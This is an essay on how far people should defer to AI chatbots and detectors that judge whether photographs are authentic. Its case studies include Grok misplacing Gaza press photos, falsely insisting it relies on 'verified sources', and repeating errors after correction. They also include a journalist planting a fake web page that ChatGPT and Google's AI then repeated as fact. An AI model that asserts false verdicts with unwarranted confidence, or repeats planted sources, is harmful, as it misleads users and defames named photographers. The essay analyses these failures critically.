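Many philosophers think testimony involves something more. As Rini puts it, a speaker implies that she is sincere and knows what she is talking about. If she is regularly wrong, people will think of her as a liar or an idiot. She wants to avoid that, so a listener has some reason to believe her even without a record of her past statements.

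A detector's score is an instrument reading. For a score of 0.62, as for a thermometer reading, it is sensible to ask whether anyone has calibrated the instrument and whether it works in this range. These questions are harder to answer for a detector. A person can test a thermometer in ice water, and the scale shows its limits, but a detector produces a score whether or not the picture came from a generator represented in its training data.

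A chatbot's answer is harder to classify as either testimony or an instrument reading. It reads like testimony, with reasons and replies to follow-up questions, but the model faces no consequences for being wrong. The company behind it may even deny that it can judge whether an image is authentic, as OpenAI's spokesperson did about ChatGPT. The answer is also a poor instrument reading, because the same picture can get a different one on another day.

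Freiman (2024) proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for cases where the output states something, the system generates and delivers it with no other human directly involved, and the recipient finds it much like something a person would say. In earlier work he called the resulting beliefs technology-based, since their source is not human, like an instrument, but their content arrives in ordinary language, like a witness's statement. A chatbot's paragraph meets all three conditions, while a detector's label meets the first two but hardly the third.

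*Taking It Not at Face Value* (2024) instead sorts beliefs by whether the recipient treats the output as an instrument reading or as testimony. This seems more useful for images, because one reply can call for both treatments. A user can treat Gemini's report that it found Google's watermark as an instrument reading. If Gemini adds that the shadows look natural, she may take this as an expert's opinion, although no expert is answerable for it.

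Neither classification makes a verdict more reliable, but the comparison shows that nobody's reputation depends on the particular answer a chatbot user receives. She therefore needs evidence that the tool is accurate on this kind of question, as she would for an instrument, though the form of the reply makes this easy to forget.

### The argument for complete deference

Suppose the user has that evidence and the tool is good. She still has to decide how to combine its verdict with her own view of the picture. Linda Zagzebski, in a 2012 book on epistemic authority, argued that she shouldn't combine them at all. She adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who had used it to explain when people should follow political and legal authorities. Philosophers call it preemption, because the authority's view takes the place of one's own reasons. For an image, the argument runs:

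1. The tool is more reliable than I am on this question.
2. If I also let my own reasons count, I will be wrong more often than if I simply follow the verdict.
3. So the verdict should replace my reasons rather than be one more reason among them.

Suppose a tool is right on 90% of images and a user on 70%, there are only two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. Out of 100 images, both would be right on 63, only the tool on 27, only the user on 7, and neither on 3. The user would get 90 right by always following the tool and 70 by always following her own judgment. If she compromised by following the tool in half of their disagreements, she would get 80, ten fewer than if she always followed it, because the tool is right in about four out of five disagreements.

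Two experiments described earlier, one with synthetic faces and the other with Groh and colleagues' 50 videos, support the second premise. In both, participants would on average have done better by always following the AI. People tend to give their own impressions too much weight when they combine them with a good verdict.

Zagzebski applied the argument to human authorities. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out a version for AI systems but rejects it. That version assumes that a machine can be an authority. Rico Hauswald has argued that some AI systems are "artificial epistemic authorities", because being in a better position to know is what makes something an authority. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. This disagreement matters little for images, because a watermark reader can detect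 a signal that no human eye can see, even though it has no expertise in any ordinary sense.

### Critics and defenders of preemption

Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people helpless when an authority goes badly wrong, because they have set aside the reasons they would need to notice the error. They may also remain stuck in a community that has taught them to trust the wrong authorities. A reader who recognises a collapsed building in Myanmar should reject Copilot's conclusion that the picture shows Saint Basil's Cathedral, but she would have no basis for doing so if she had let that conclusion replace her own reasons.

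Lange thinks this problem is worse with AI. He argues that people can catch a human authority in a contradiction or notice her hesitating, whereas AI systems show no such signs of failure. This isn't quite right about chatbots, which do hedge and sometimes contradict themselves. But these signs are misleading, because chatbots often hedge correct answers too.

Christoph Jäger's objection applies even when the authority is right. Suppose a user has traced a picture to a news article from 2022, and a chatbot then tells her the picture is old. If the verdict replaces her reasons, she gives up a link she could show to anyone for an answer she can't explain. If she later learns that the chatbot is unreliable, she has no reason left to believe the picture is old, even though she had already found proof.

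Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend a more modest form of preemption. They start from the ordinary principle that I lose the right to rely on my judgement of something when I have evidence that I am bad at judging it. On their view, I also lose that right when I learn that a much more competent source has assessed the same matter. I can still rely on evidence that the source is broken, biased or outside its field, so an absurd answer can be a reason to stop treating it as an authority. This view deals reasonably well with the Saint Basil's Cathedral example, but it does less for Jäger's user, who needs her link whether or not she is good at judging pictures.

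Lange prefers to treat the AI's output as a weighty reason alongside the user's own. In his account, she should withhold or reconsider her deference in any of four cases:

- The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- She has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider.

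Otherwise she defers. In practice this is close to what Constantin and Grundmann recommend, because under both accounts she relies on a good source until something counts against it. The two accounts are most likely to differ in the fourth case, which is very common with images.

### Where the premises fail for images

Whether the tool is more reliable than the user depends on the question, the tool, the user and even which verdict it gives. The tool is plainly more reliable at detecting a hidden watermark. On portraits, GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than people in their 60s but only slightly better than people in their 20s. Even the best general models missed many of the fakes that had really circulated, and a user who receives an "authentic" verdict does not know whether she would have done better. If she asks a detector about a caption, it is not more reliable than she is.

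A user also needs a better reason to stop checking than that the tool judges images more reliably than she does. She can often run a reverse image search, and two minutes of searching may give her a more reliable answer than the tool. Most of the chatbots did worse on the Valencia flood photograph than such a search would have.

The other premise, that her own reasons would only add error, fails when she has evidence the tool lacks. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) quotes Grundmann himself as writing that superiority in knowledge depends on two separate things, the evidence someone has and how well she reasons from it. A doctor normally has both advantages, because the patient tells her the symptoms. A chatbot may have only a picture and the words "is this real?". The user may know that the street in the picture is her own, or that it wasn't raining there last night.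 The Kim Jong-un deepfake was such a case, because viewers knew things about Kim that the model could not use.

Letting a detector's verdict replace what you already know can lead to a large error. Suppose a picture editor receives a photograph from someone she has worked with for ten years, and puts the chance that it is fake at 1%. The detector from the earlier worked example then flags it. Combining the verdict with what she knows should raise her estimate to about 15%. If she instead starts from even odds, she will be 95% sure that the photograph is fake.

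A defender of preemption can fairly reply that the detector was never an authority on this photographer's work, since most of its "fake" verdicts on it would be wrong. But the editor can only tell this from what she knows about the photographer, so she has not set her own reasons aside.

It helps to separate what she sees in the picture from what she knows about the world. Her feeling that the hands look odd comes from the same pixels that the tool has examined, so she should mostly disregard it if tests show that the tool judges such pictures much better than she does. She should still use what she knows about the photographer, the street or the weather, because that information is not in the pixels. With a chatbot, she can also add it to her question and ask again, as Lange suggests, but a detector can't use it.

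### Why a tool's own verdicts cannot show that it is reliable

All of this requires the user to know roughly how reliable the tool is, which they can't learn from its verdicts alone. In a 2000 paper, Jonathan Vogel described a driver who never checks her fuel gauge against the tank. Whenever the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right again. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is always accurate. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping.

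Vogel meant it as an objection to reliabilism, the theory that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, the theory seems to allow each of her steps, yet she learns nothing about the gauge by taking them. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem also affects any other theory on which a person can gain knowledge from a source before having any reason to think it reliable.

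People can easily make the same mistake with images. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether each of 20 pictures is real, and it calls 12 real and 8 fake. She believes every answer, so she concludes that it was right 20 times out of 20. She would have given it the same perfect score if it had answered at random. Few people keep such a tally, but someone who never hears about a tool's errors can easily come to feel that it "has never been wrong".

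If a user asks the chatbot whether it is sure, or how accurate it usually is, the answer still comes from the source whose reliability is in doubt. Reading the articles it cites is better, provided the user checks whether they show the picture in question.

A user can easily check an image tool independently by trying it on pictures whose origin she already knows, whereas there may be no fully independent check on the senses, because any test of them also uses them. Photographs she took herself and never posted online are good for measuring false alarms, and pictures she generated are good for measuring misses.

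Such a test can expose a bad tool, but passing it is only weak evidence that a tool is good. If a detector clears all 20 of her photographs, its true false alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. At that rate, even if it caught 90% of fakes, a "fake" verdict would have a likelihood ratio of only about 6. Her holiday photographs are also a poor guide to how the detector will perform on a picture from a war zone that has passed through five messaging apps. To find that out, she has to rely on someone who has tested it on many similar pictures, so she still depends on other people, as Hardwig would have predicted.

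### Choosing between tools that disagree

Hardwig left open how a patient should choose between doctors who disagree, a practical problem he called "often excruciating". Alvin Goldman addressed it in a 2001 paper, describing five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts. Suppose Grok calls the photograph of the burning apartment block real, while a detector flags it as AI-generated.

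The user can start with the tool's arguments. Goldman distinguished between statements that only experts can assess and statements that a novice can check. He also warned that smooth speakers may seem better informed than they are. That warning matters even more with chatbots, because they write smoothly whether they are right or wrong. The user can't do much with a mention of "consistent lighting" from Grok, but if it links to an agency page carrying the same photograph, she can open the page and look. The detector gives no argument, which is a disadvantage, but it also means she can't be misled by one.

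Agreement from other experts is another of Goldman's kinds of evidence, but it counts only if they have not simply followed the first. If five chatbots all rely on the same mistaken post, their agreement is little better as evidence than one chatbot's answer.

She needs an assessment of the tool from someone qualified to judge it. For doctors, degrees and licences serve this purpose. The nearest equivalent for an image tool is a test by outside researchers that included both fakes and authentic images of the kind she is asking about. A company's own claim of "99% accuracy" is weaker evidence because the company is judging its own product. If an outside test found that the detector often flags compressed photographs as fake, and her image is a screenshot of a screenshot, she has good reason to discount its verdict.

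Goldman also told novices to look for interests and biases, and Hardwig accepted these as grounds for refusing to defer. A company that sells detection tools benefits when customers believe they work, and a platform may want its own chatbot to look useful. These interests are weak evidence about any single verdict, and they matter less than the detector's threshold, which favors one kind of error over the other.

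The remaining kind of evidence is past performance, which is probably the most useful. A novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The truth about an image sometimes emerges later too, when the photographer comes forward or a forger confesses. A user who wrote down each verdict at the time and compared it with what emerged could judge the tool's record without relying on the tool's own verdicts to show that it is reliable. She would have to use the original verdict, not one that the chatbot gave after fact checks had appeared. Most people ask about images far too rarely to build such a record, but a newsroom could.

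If these tests still leave her undecided between Grok and the detector, the disagreement between the two tools is a reason to treat neither verdict as final and to follow Hardwig's advice to suspend belief.

### When she may stop

Lange concludes that few current AI systems could easily qualify as authorities. Narrow medical imaging tools come closest when they are clinically validated, work in a well-defined domain and let doctors question odd results. Chatbots that answer any question about any picture are close to the opposite. But a tool can settle one question for one person without being an authority on everything.

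How good it has to be depends on what she would lose by stopping too soon. Another check is worth making if

*chance that the verdict is wrong × chance that the check would reveal it × cost of the mistake*

is greater than the cost of the check. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the verdict is wrong, and a ten-minute search would catch half of such errors. If the user would give an hour to undo the mistake of sending a fake to a few friends, the search is worth about 3 minutes to her, so she can reasonably stop. If an editor would lose a 40-hour working week dealing with a fake on her front page, the same search is worth 120 minutes to her, and she can't. The costs to other people belong in the sum as well, such as the harm to someone whom the picture falsely shows committing a crime.

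Letting a tool settle the question is then reasonable under these conditions:

- The tool can answer the question that she is actually asking.
- Someone other than the tool and its maker has measured how often this kind of verdict is right, on similar images.
- She has no relevant information that the tool lacked, or she has taken it into account herself.
- No comparably reliable source disagrees.
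- A further check would cost more than it is likely to save.

A watermark reader that finds Google's mark comes close to meeting them all if she wants to know whether AI made or edited the picture, but it doesn't show whether the event took place. A "fake" verdict from Gemini 3.8 Flash can be enough for her to decide not to forward a picture of unknown origin. If she first thought there was a 10% chance that the picture was fake, she should now be about 81% sure, and she loses almost nothing by not sending it. The same verdict is not enough for her to accuse the photographer in public, because there is still nearly a one in five chance that he is innocent.

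A chatbot's "authentic" verdict on a picture posted an hour ago fails most of the conditions for relying on it. Nobody has measured how reliable such verdicts are in the first hour, the person who posted the picture can often supply facts that the chatbot lacks, and a mistake may spread quickly. A reader who has no time to ask that person can wait to share the picture until someone has asked.

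## How trust passes from an unknown source through the tool

People who post a picture often did not take it. They may have copied it from a friend, who had copied it from a page that named no photographer. By the time someone asks a chatbot about it, the picture has passed along a chain of trust, in which each person or tool relies on the one before. Usually the poster relies on an unknown maker, the chatbot relies on the poster's image and caption, the person asking relies on the chatbot, and everyone who sees the answer relies on the person who asked.

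### What each step establishes

The photograph of the burning apartment block from the opening example might pass along the chain like this:

| Step | What it establishes | How the next in line tends to take it |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown maker releases the picture | Nothing beyond the picture itself | Somebody stood there with a camera |
| An account posts it with a city's name and "last night" | Somebody chose those words for this picture | The account knows where the picture came from |
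| A user sends the post to Grok | The picture is online with this caption | The caption is information about the picture |
| Grok answers that it is real | At most, the picture looks like a photograph and the search found nothing against the post | Grok has traced the picture |
| The user repeats the answer | Grok gave that answer | Somebody has checked the story |

Nobody in this chain has to lie for the last reader to become much more confident than the evidence allows.

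People commonly take a verdict on an image's origin, caption or claim as covering all three, and chatbots can make the same mistake. In July 2025, AI-generated pictures circulated of Egyptians throwing bottles of food into the sea, hoping they would reach Gaza. People really had done this, and two broadcasters had shown footage of a man throwing bottles. When a user asked Grok whether the pictures were AI-generated, Poynter (2025) reported, it replied, "No, these images are not AI-generated", and added that they showed a real event. The event was real, but that is not evidence of who made the pictures, and two of them carried Grok's own visible mark.

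The other mistake is to lose sight of the source. Before asking Grok, the user would have said "an account I've never heard of posted this". Afterwards she says "Grok confirmed it". The maker is still unknown, but the sentence people repeat no longer mentions him. If Grok had only the picture, the caption and some posts that copied them, all of the evidence still comes from him. Citing the tool is fair when it has found something beyond the post, such as an agency page with the photographer's name. Readers can check whether the answer identifies the photographer. It usually won't, since only about three in ten of the Grok answers in Wack and Warren's sample named or linked any source.

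### The arithmetic of a chain

Even when each step in a chain of trust seems likely, the probability that all of them hold can be less than one half. Suppose a user thinks there is a 0.8 probability that nobody altered or generated a picture. If nobody did, she thinks there is a 0.7 probability that it shows the claimed event, and if it does, a 0.8 probability that the larger claim built on it is true. The probability that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.448, or about 0.45.

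Suppose that a perfect detector labels the picture authentic. The probability that the picture is authentic rises from 0.8 to 1, but the probability that the post is right rises only to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. If the verdict makes her certain of the post, she over-trusts it, even though it is correct, because the post still has a 44% chance of being wrong.

Real tools help less. With the error rates that Yu and colleagues measured for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an "authentic" verdict would raise the 0.8 to about 0.91:

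| What the user learns | Probability that picture, caption and claim all hold |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash calls the picture authentic | 0.51 |
| A perfect detector calls the picture authentic | 0.56 |
| The original turns up, with a reliable record of place and date | 0.80 |

Finding the original is the most useful check because the user learns both whether the picture is authentic and whether it shows the claimed event. If both are true, only the larger claim remains in doubt. A user who can ask just one question therefore learns more by asking where the picture was first published than by asking whether AI made it.

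These figures are the probability that the picture supports the claim as the post says it does. The claim may be true even if the picture is fake or miscaptioned. If the chance of the claim being true in that case is 40%, its probability starts at about 0.62, and proof that the picture is fake lowers it to 0.40. Concluding from a "fake" verdict that the event never happened is the same mistake as concluding from an "authentic" verdict that it did.

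### The Gaza photographs

In late July and early August 2025, Grok misidentified several press photographs of hungry children in Gaza as old pictures from Iraq or Yemen. The photographers were known and the captions were correct, so Grok's answers gave users a false reason to doubt photographs that had a reliable source.

On 26 July Abdel Kareem Hana of the Associated Press photographed a distraught girl in a crowd struggling for food in Gaza City. Newspapers around the world put the picture on their front pages. An account on X posted it the next day, correctly saying that the girl was in Gaza, and the post drew more than five million views. One user asked Grok whether the picture was from 2014 and whether the account was propagandist. Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, a fact check for the Australian news agency AAP, reports that Grok said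 the picture showed a girl from the Yazidi minority fleeing the Islamic State group in Iraq in August 2014, "per Reuters and multiple fact-checks". Grok then treated its own error as evidence against the account, saying that the account often posted sensational content and that the supposed misattribution was in line with propaganda tactics.

The mention of Reuters made the answer look checkable, and in a sense it was. Another of Grok's replies named a Reuters photographer, Rodi Said, and Dirga found that he had photographed Yazidi refugees in 2014, including a girl of similar age and features, but that none of his pictures matched. A reader who looked up only the name would have found genuine photographs of Yazidi refugees and felt reassured. To see the mismatch, she would have had to compare the pictures themselves. Grok's replies also gave different dates, 10 August in one and 11 August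 in another, but a user who saw only one reply could not have noticed.

Other users objected, and on 28 July Grok replied that the photograph was genuine, credited Hana and gave the right date. About 30 hours later it again described the image as "confirmed" to show a Yazidi girl in Iraq. Corrections evidently did not carry over from one conversation to the next, so a user who saw Grok apologise could not assume it would not repeat the mistake.

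According to *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025), from the German broadcaster DW, many users repeated Grok's wrong answers to dismiss the photograph as misinformation, and many used them to argue that hunger in Gaza was less severe than reported. DW's fact-checkers had traced the photograph to AP with a reverse image search.

Something similar happened after US senator Bernie Sanders posted two photographs of a malnourished two-year-old, Yazan Abu Ful, to rebut the Israeli prime minister's statement that there was no starvation in Gaza. A user asked Grok a neutral question, "What year are these images from?" Grok wrongly said that they were from 2016 and showed children in a hospital in Hodeida, Yemen. *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot* (Atkinson, 2025) reports that Jehad Alshrafi took them for AP on 23 July 2025 in the Shati refugee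 camp. Commenters repeated Grok's answer throughout the thread, and others posted it on Facebook, where readers saw it without the original exchange.

If Grok had been right that the pictures came from Yemen, Sanders would have made an embarrassing mistake, but his mistake would have had very little bearing on whether people in Gaza were starving. That claim rested on other evidence, including the World Health Organization's count of 74 deaths related to malnutrition in 2025, 63 of them in July. Even with the correct caption, the pictures don't settle the claim. DW notes that Yazan reportedly had a genetic disease as well as malnutrition, so a photograph of him could not show by itself how much of his condition was due to a lack of food.

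Grok's wrong answers also led people to accuse those who shared real photographs. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) describes two pictures that Omar al-Qattaa took for the French news agency AFP. One, from 2 August 2025, shows nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas, who weighed nine kilograms, in her mother's arms in Gaza City. Grok identified her as Amal Hussain, a seven-year-old in Yemen in 2018. Social media users then accused Aymeric Caron, a left-wing member of the French parliament who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. The other picture, from July, had appeared in the newspaper *Libération*. Grok placed it in Yemen in 2016, and readers accused the paper of manipulation. When a user challenged the answer about Mariam, Grok replied, "I do not spread fake news; I base my answers on verified sources." In a later reply, Grok labelled the answer an error, but it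 repeated the answer the next day.

The accusers had only a chatbot's reply to set against the word of a named photographer, a news agency and a newspaper, all of whom could lose their reputations over a false caption. Suppose that 2% of credited agency photographs have a wrong caption, and that a chatbot rejects 80% of wrong captions but also 20% of right ones. A rejection should then raise a reader's estimate of the chance that the caption is wrong from 2% to about 7.5%, so an accusation based on the verdict alone would be false more than nine times in ten.

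It isn't clear why Grok got these photographs wrong. Adam Berry, an AI researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, pointed Dirga to Grok's published instructions, which told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. He suspected that this had played a part. If he was right, users who trust Grok's verdict are also trusting the company that writes its instructions, though they rarely think about it. But Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral, also placed Mariam in Yemen when AFP showed it her picture, even though its training material includes AFP's articles. Grok's instructions can't explain that mistake. A simpler explanation for both chatbots' mistakes would be that a description such as "emaciated child in her mother's arms" also fits well-known pictures of the famine in Yemen.

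People who saw the photographs on X were unlikely to see a correction next to them. Under Community Notes rules, X can display a note that flags a post as misleading, but not one that confirms a post as accurate. Wack and Warren found that volunteers had written 2,981 notes verifying posts that users had asked Grok about, and none of them could appear. A note can appear under a false reply, but this seems to be very rare. Only one of the 5,384 replies in the sample had a displayed note.

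Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's answers typically reach only small audiences, so most of them probably do little harm of this kind. The Gaza answers reached more people because they appeared under already popular posts and because people copied them into their own posts.

### The Elizaldy Co image

The person who made the image of Elizaldy Co was fairly open about using AI, but that information was lost as the image spread. Co, a Philippine politician also known as Zaldy, had resigned from the House of Representatives and was abroad during a scandal over corruption in flood-control projects. On 3 October 2025 a member of a Facebook group called AI Prompt Party posted pictures of him apparently walking down a street and reaching out to block the camera. The member included the full prompt given to the image generator, a request for a "hyper-realistic candid photo" that was blurred and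 shaky, as if someone had taken it in a hurry on a phone.

Anyone who saw the pictures in that group knew they were AI-generated. Three days later, other accounts began posting them without the prompt. *‘Zaldy Co in Portugal’ photo AI-GENERATED* (VERA Files, 2025) quotes one caption in Filipino, which said that Co, whom people had thought was ill and in a wheelchair, had been caught on camera in Portugal and couldn't hide because there are Filipinos everywhere. At least three users posted the pictures with no sign that they were AI-generated, and their posts got more than 85,700 reactions and 21,180 shares.

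People trying to find Co then asked Google's AI Mode, a chatbot built into its search engine, whether the image was real, and it said yes. AFP's fact-checkers later found that a web developer in the Philippines had made the image with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. *AI's blind spot* (Eugenio, Romero and Chopra, 2025) quotes him as saying he made it "for fun" and reports that he was shocked at how far it had spread. He had added the words "AI generated" to his post, but that did not change the copies.

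The verdict was wrong about the image's origin. But even if the photograph of Co had been real and the tool had correctly called it "authentic", most of the caption would still have been unsupported. A blurred street can be hard to identify, a picture of a man walking is little evidence of whether he needs treatment, and nothing in the image would show the date.

A Google tool could fail to recognise a Google picture because the generator, the chatbot and the program that reads Google's SynthID watermark are separate systems, and a question to one doesn't necessarily reach the others. VERA Files, which had early access to that program, says that every image made with Google's AI tools carries the watermark. AI Mode's answer suggests that it did not use the program, or that the watermark had not survived the reposting. Google did not respond to AFP's questions. Eugenio and colleagues describe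 another failure from the same month, when people shared an image of men marching with flags and torches during protests in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Google's Gemini had generated the image, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot labelled it a genuine picture of the protest.

The decisive evidence about Co's picture, as with Hana's, came from the original source, which was found through a reverse image search. VERA Files used this method to find the Facebook group. It also ran the published prompt through Gemini and got a very similar picture, which supports the finding, though the maker's own account is stronger evidence. Users who asked a chatbot got a statement about the picture, but they needed a way to trace it to whoever had made it.

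### What the tool relies on

When a chatbot answers by searching the web, its user also relies on the people who wrote the pages it finds. A trial that Full Fact began in February 2026 illustrates how much this matters. The charity's reporters wrote neutral questions about claims they were checking, then put each question to Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models shortly before publishing their article and again afterwards.

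In the first five months they recorded 39 major errors. Full Fact lists 33 that occurred before its articles appeared, some of them made by several chatbots. In 14 of these, a chatbot accepted a fake or edited picture or video as real, such as an image of burning ambulances that seemed to show an actual arson attack in London. In ten, a chatbot gave the wrong place, date or event for an authentic image, as when Grok said that a traffic jam in Armenia showed people leaving Crimea. In two, ChatGPT mistook scenes from a video game and a television series for real combat. Only one error was a false claim that real footage was fake, and that footage showed a market fire in 2020. The other six did not involve pictures or video.

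The list can't show how often chatbots dismiss authentic images, because fact-checkers mostly look into claims they suspect are false. It also doesn't give an error rate, since Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a connection meant for software developers, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had sent links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its own website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The first two objections are fair, so the trial is a poor guide to what someone using the current apps would see. Google's retest is less convincing because it took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, by which time there were probably published fact checks for Gemini to find. It is therefore weak evidence of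 what Gemini would have answered on the first day.

After Full Fact published its article, many of the answers improved, often citing it. The charity lists six errors from this stage, five of which were repeats. Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to reject an AI-generated picture of Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II spacecraft, while two other Gemini models still called it real. Grok dropped a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then claimed he wasn't the mayor.

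In the successful cases, the user was relying on Full Fact's reporters through a chatbot. The reporters deserve that trust, but the chatbot's answer adds nothing to their article. Someone who reads the article and then gets the same conclusion from a chatbot still has only one piece of evidence, even if it feels like two.

A chatbot can also pass on claims from a bad source. When the charity Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, the answer was correct that there were no such reports. But it also included a claim that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, with links to fake news articles of the kind Full Fact often debunks.

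Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, showed how little it can take to plant such a source. In early 2026 he published an article on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota contest that had never happened. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating it as fact, he said in Scientific American's interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He then revealed the trick in a BBC article. He had also invented a list of traffic police officers who were good with hula hoops. When the interviewer searched for it during the interview, Google's AI summary described the officers by name.

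This was an unusually easy target. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that practically nobody searches for hot-dog-eating journalists, so a single page could dominate the subject. The trick would presumably be much harder with a question that thousands of reliable pages already answer. But a picture of an event from an hour ago is closer to the hot-dog case, because there may be only a few pages about it, and the person who invented the caption may have written the first one.

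The News International's *You can easily trick AI into spreading lies, experts warn* notes that AI search tools may rely on a single source, and that people click on source links less often when an AI summary appears. In an ordinary list of search results, readers would have seen that the hot dog ranking came from Germain's own site and might have doubted it, but the summary removes that clue.

### How a claim returns as its own confirmation

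Circular sourcing happens when a source that seems to confirm a claim got it, directly or indirectly, from the claim itself. With images, this can happen without anyone planning it. The charity Full Fact encountered it in 2025 when it searched for frames from misleading videos with Google Lens, a visual search tool that sometimes puts an AI-written summary above its results. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) reports that the summaries for at least ten videos failed to identify the material as inauthentic or made false claims about it. For four of the videos, the summary repeated the claim Full Fact had debunked.

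Google blamed the search results. A spokesperson explained that the search had found web pages and social media posts in which the matching picture appeared next to false information, and that the summary drew on them. One of the four videos appears to show crowds on a beach in Goa, India, though posts said that it showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover. If Google's explanation holds for that video, the claim came back like this:

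1. An account posts the video and says that it was filmed in Dover.
2. Other accounts copy the video along with the caption.
3. A user who doubts the caption searches for a frame from the video.
4. The search matches the frame to the copies, and the AI summarises the words that it finds beside them.
5. The user reads that the image shows people on "Dover Beach, a pebble beach on the coast of England" and takes this as a check on the post.

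The user acted sensibly at the third step, and the visual match was correct. But a match shows only that the same picture appears elsewhere. Whoever made each copy supplied its caption, and repeating a caption, even a thousand times, adds no evidence that it is true.

Such a confirmation is weak evidence. Suppose a tool finds the original in 40% of cases and then answers correctly, and otherwise repeats the caption it finds on the copies. It will confirm every true caption and 60% of the false ones. A confirmation is then only about 1.7 times as probable for a true caption as for a false one, which would raise the 0.7 in the earlier example to 0.80. If the tool always repeats the caption it finds, it confirms true and false captions alike, and the 0.7 stays the same.

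A tool's own answers can also become sources for its later ones. Grok draws on current discussions on X, according to Bobek and colleagues, and posts its replies there. In the last days of July 2025, X was full of posts saying that Hana's photograph came from Iraq, many of them quoting Grok. A later search could have found these posts and offered them as apparent support. Nobody has shown that this is why Grok returned to its error after correcting it, and chance variation between answers would also explain it.

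Even a refutation can help a false claim persist. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take Germain's title by inventing a contest of her own, and failed. Germain thinks the main reason was his BBC article, which said the ranking was false but gave it more weight in searches by repeating it. This is his guess, made in a light-hearted interview, and Full Fact's trial suggests that refutations more often improve the answers. Still, a chatbot that picks up a claim may not pick up the refutation.

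Publication dates can sometimes identify a source that didn't copy a false caption. Another of the four videos supposedly showed the Air India plane that crashed in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, and the AI summary included the same claim. The footage actually showed a plane leaving Heathrow in May 2024. A single copy posted before the crash would have disproved the caption, however many later pages repeated it, because it couldn't have taken its information from a post about the crash.

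## What makes a second check independent

A second check on a verdict is useful if it has a good chance of being right when the first is wrong. An early copy of the Heathrow footage is an example of such a check.

A second check is independent if it doesn't tend to be wrong about the same images as the first. Using a different source isn't enough, since two chatbots from rival companies may both repeat the same false caption. One person can make two independent checks, for example by running a detector on a picture and then phoning a friend who lives on the street it shows.

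### How much a second verdict adds

Suppose that two checks are each wrong about a share *e* of images. Their errors have a correlation *r*, which is 0 if an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always go wrong together. The share of images on which both are wrong is then

*e² + r × e × (1 − e)*

The share of images that both checks get wrong is the share they would both get wrong by coincidence plus what shared causes add. If each check is wrong on 10% of images, both are wrong on 1% when their errors are independent, and on 5.5% when the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.5. So when the first check is wrong, an independent second check is also wrong 10% of the time, while the correlated one is also wrong 55% of the time.

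Suppose that half of the images are fakes and that two checks are each right 90% of the time, on fakes and authentic images alike. If the checks are independent, they are both right on 81% of images and both wrong on 1%, so when they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time. If their errors have a correlation (*r*) of 0.5, they are both right on 85.5% and both wrong on 5.5%, so when they agree, they are right only 94% of the time.

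The difference is larger when fakes are rarer:

| Correlation between errors | Second check repeats an error | Agreed "fake" is right, if half are fakes | Agreed "fake" is right, if a tenth are fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 96.7% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 94.0% | 63% |
| 1 | 100% | 90.0% | 50% |

Correlated checks also agree more often. In this example, they agree on 91% of images when *r* is 0.5, compared with 82% when it is 0. A user who notices that two tools nearly always agree may take this as a sign that both are good, when they agree partly because they make the same mistakes.

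A useful second check has to be reasonably accurate as well as independent. A coin toss is independent of every detector but provides no evidence. Users can rarely look up *r* for a pair of tools, but they can often see what the two checks have in common.

### Asking the same tool again

The easiest second check is to repeat the question, which can help a little because chatbots' answers vary between attempts. Suppose a chatbot gets 8% of images wrong every time, because of something in the picture or the caption, and answers at random on another 4%. A single answer is then right 90% of the time, and an answer given twice in a row is right 90.8% of the time, so a matching second answer adds almost nothing. A changed answer is more informative, because it shows that the chatbot was unsure.

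In July 2026 Google fixed a fault in Gemini that had made its answers to repeated questions misleading. In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk describes how the site noticed Gemini contradicting itself about whether a video had Google's SynthID watermark. He then opened four chats, two for photos and two for videos. In each he uploaded one real file and one AI-generated file and asked whether each had the watermark. Gemini always gave the second file the same result as the first, so it reported a watermark on a real video that followed an AI-generated one, and none on an AI-generated video that followed a real one. Each time, a graphic appeared to show that Gemini was contacting the detection tool.

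This fault would have misled careful users in particular. Someone who first tested the watermark reader on an AI picture of her own would have seen it correctly find the watermark. If she then uploaded the doubtful picture in the same chat, she would have got "watermark found" again, whether or not the picture had one. Schenk recommended starting a new chat for every file until Google announced the fix, which his own tests appeared to confirm.

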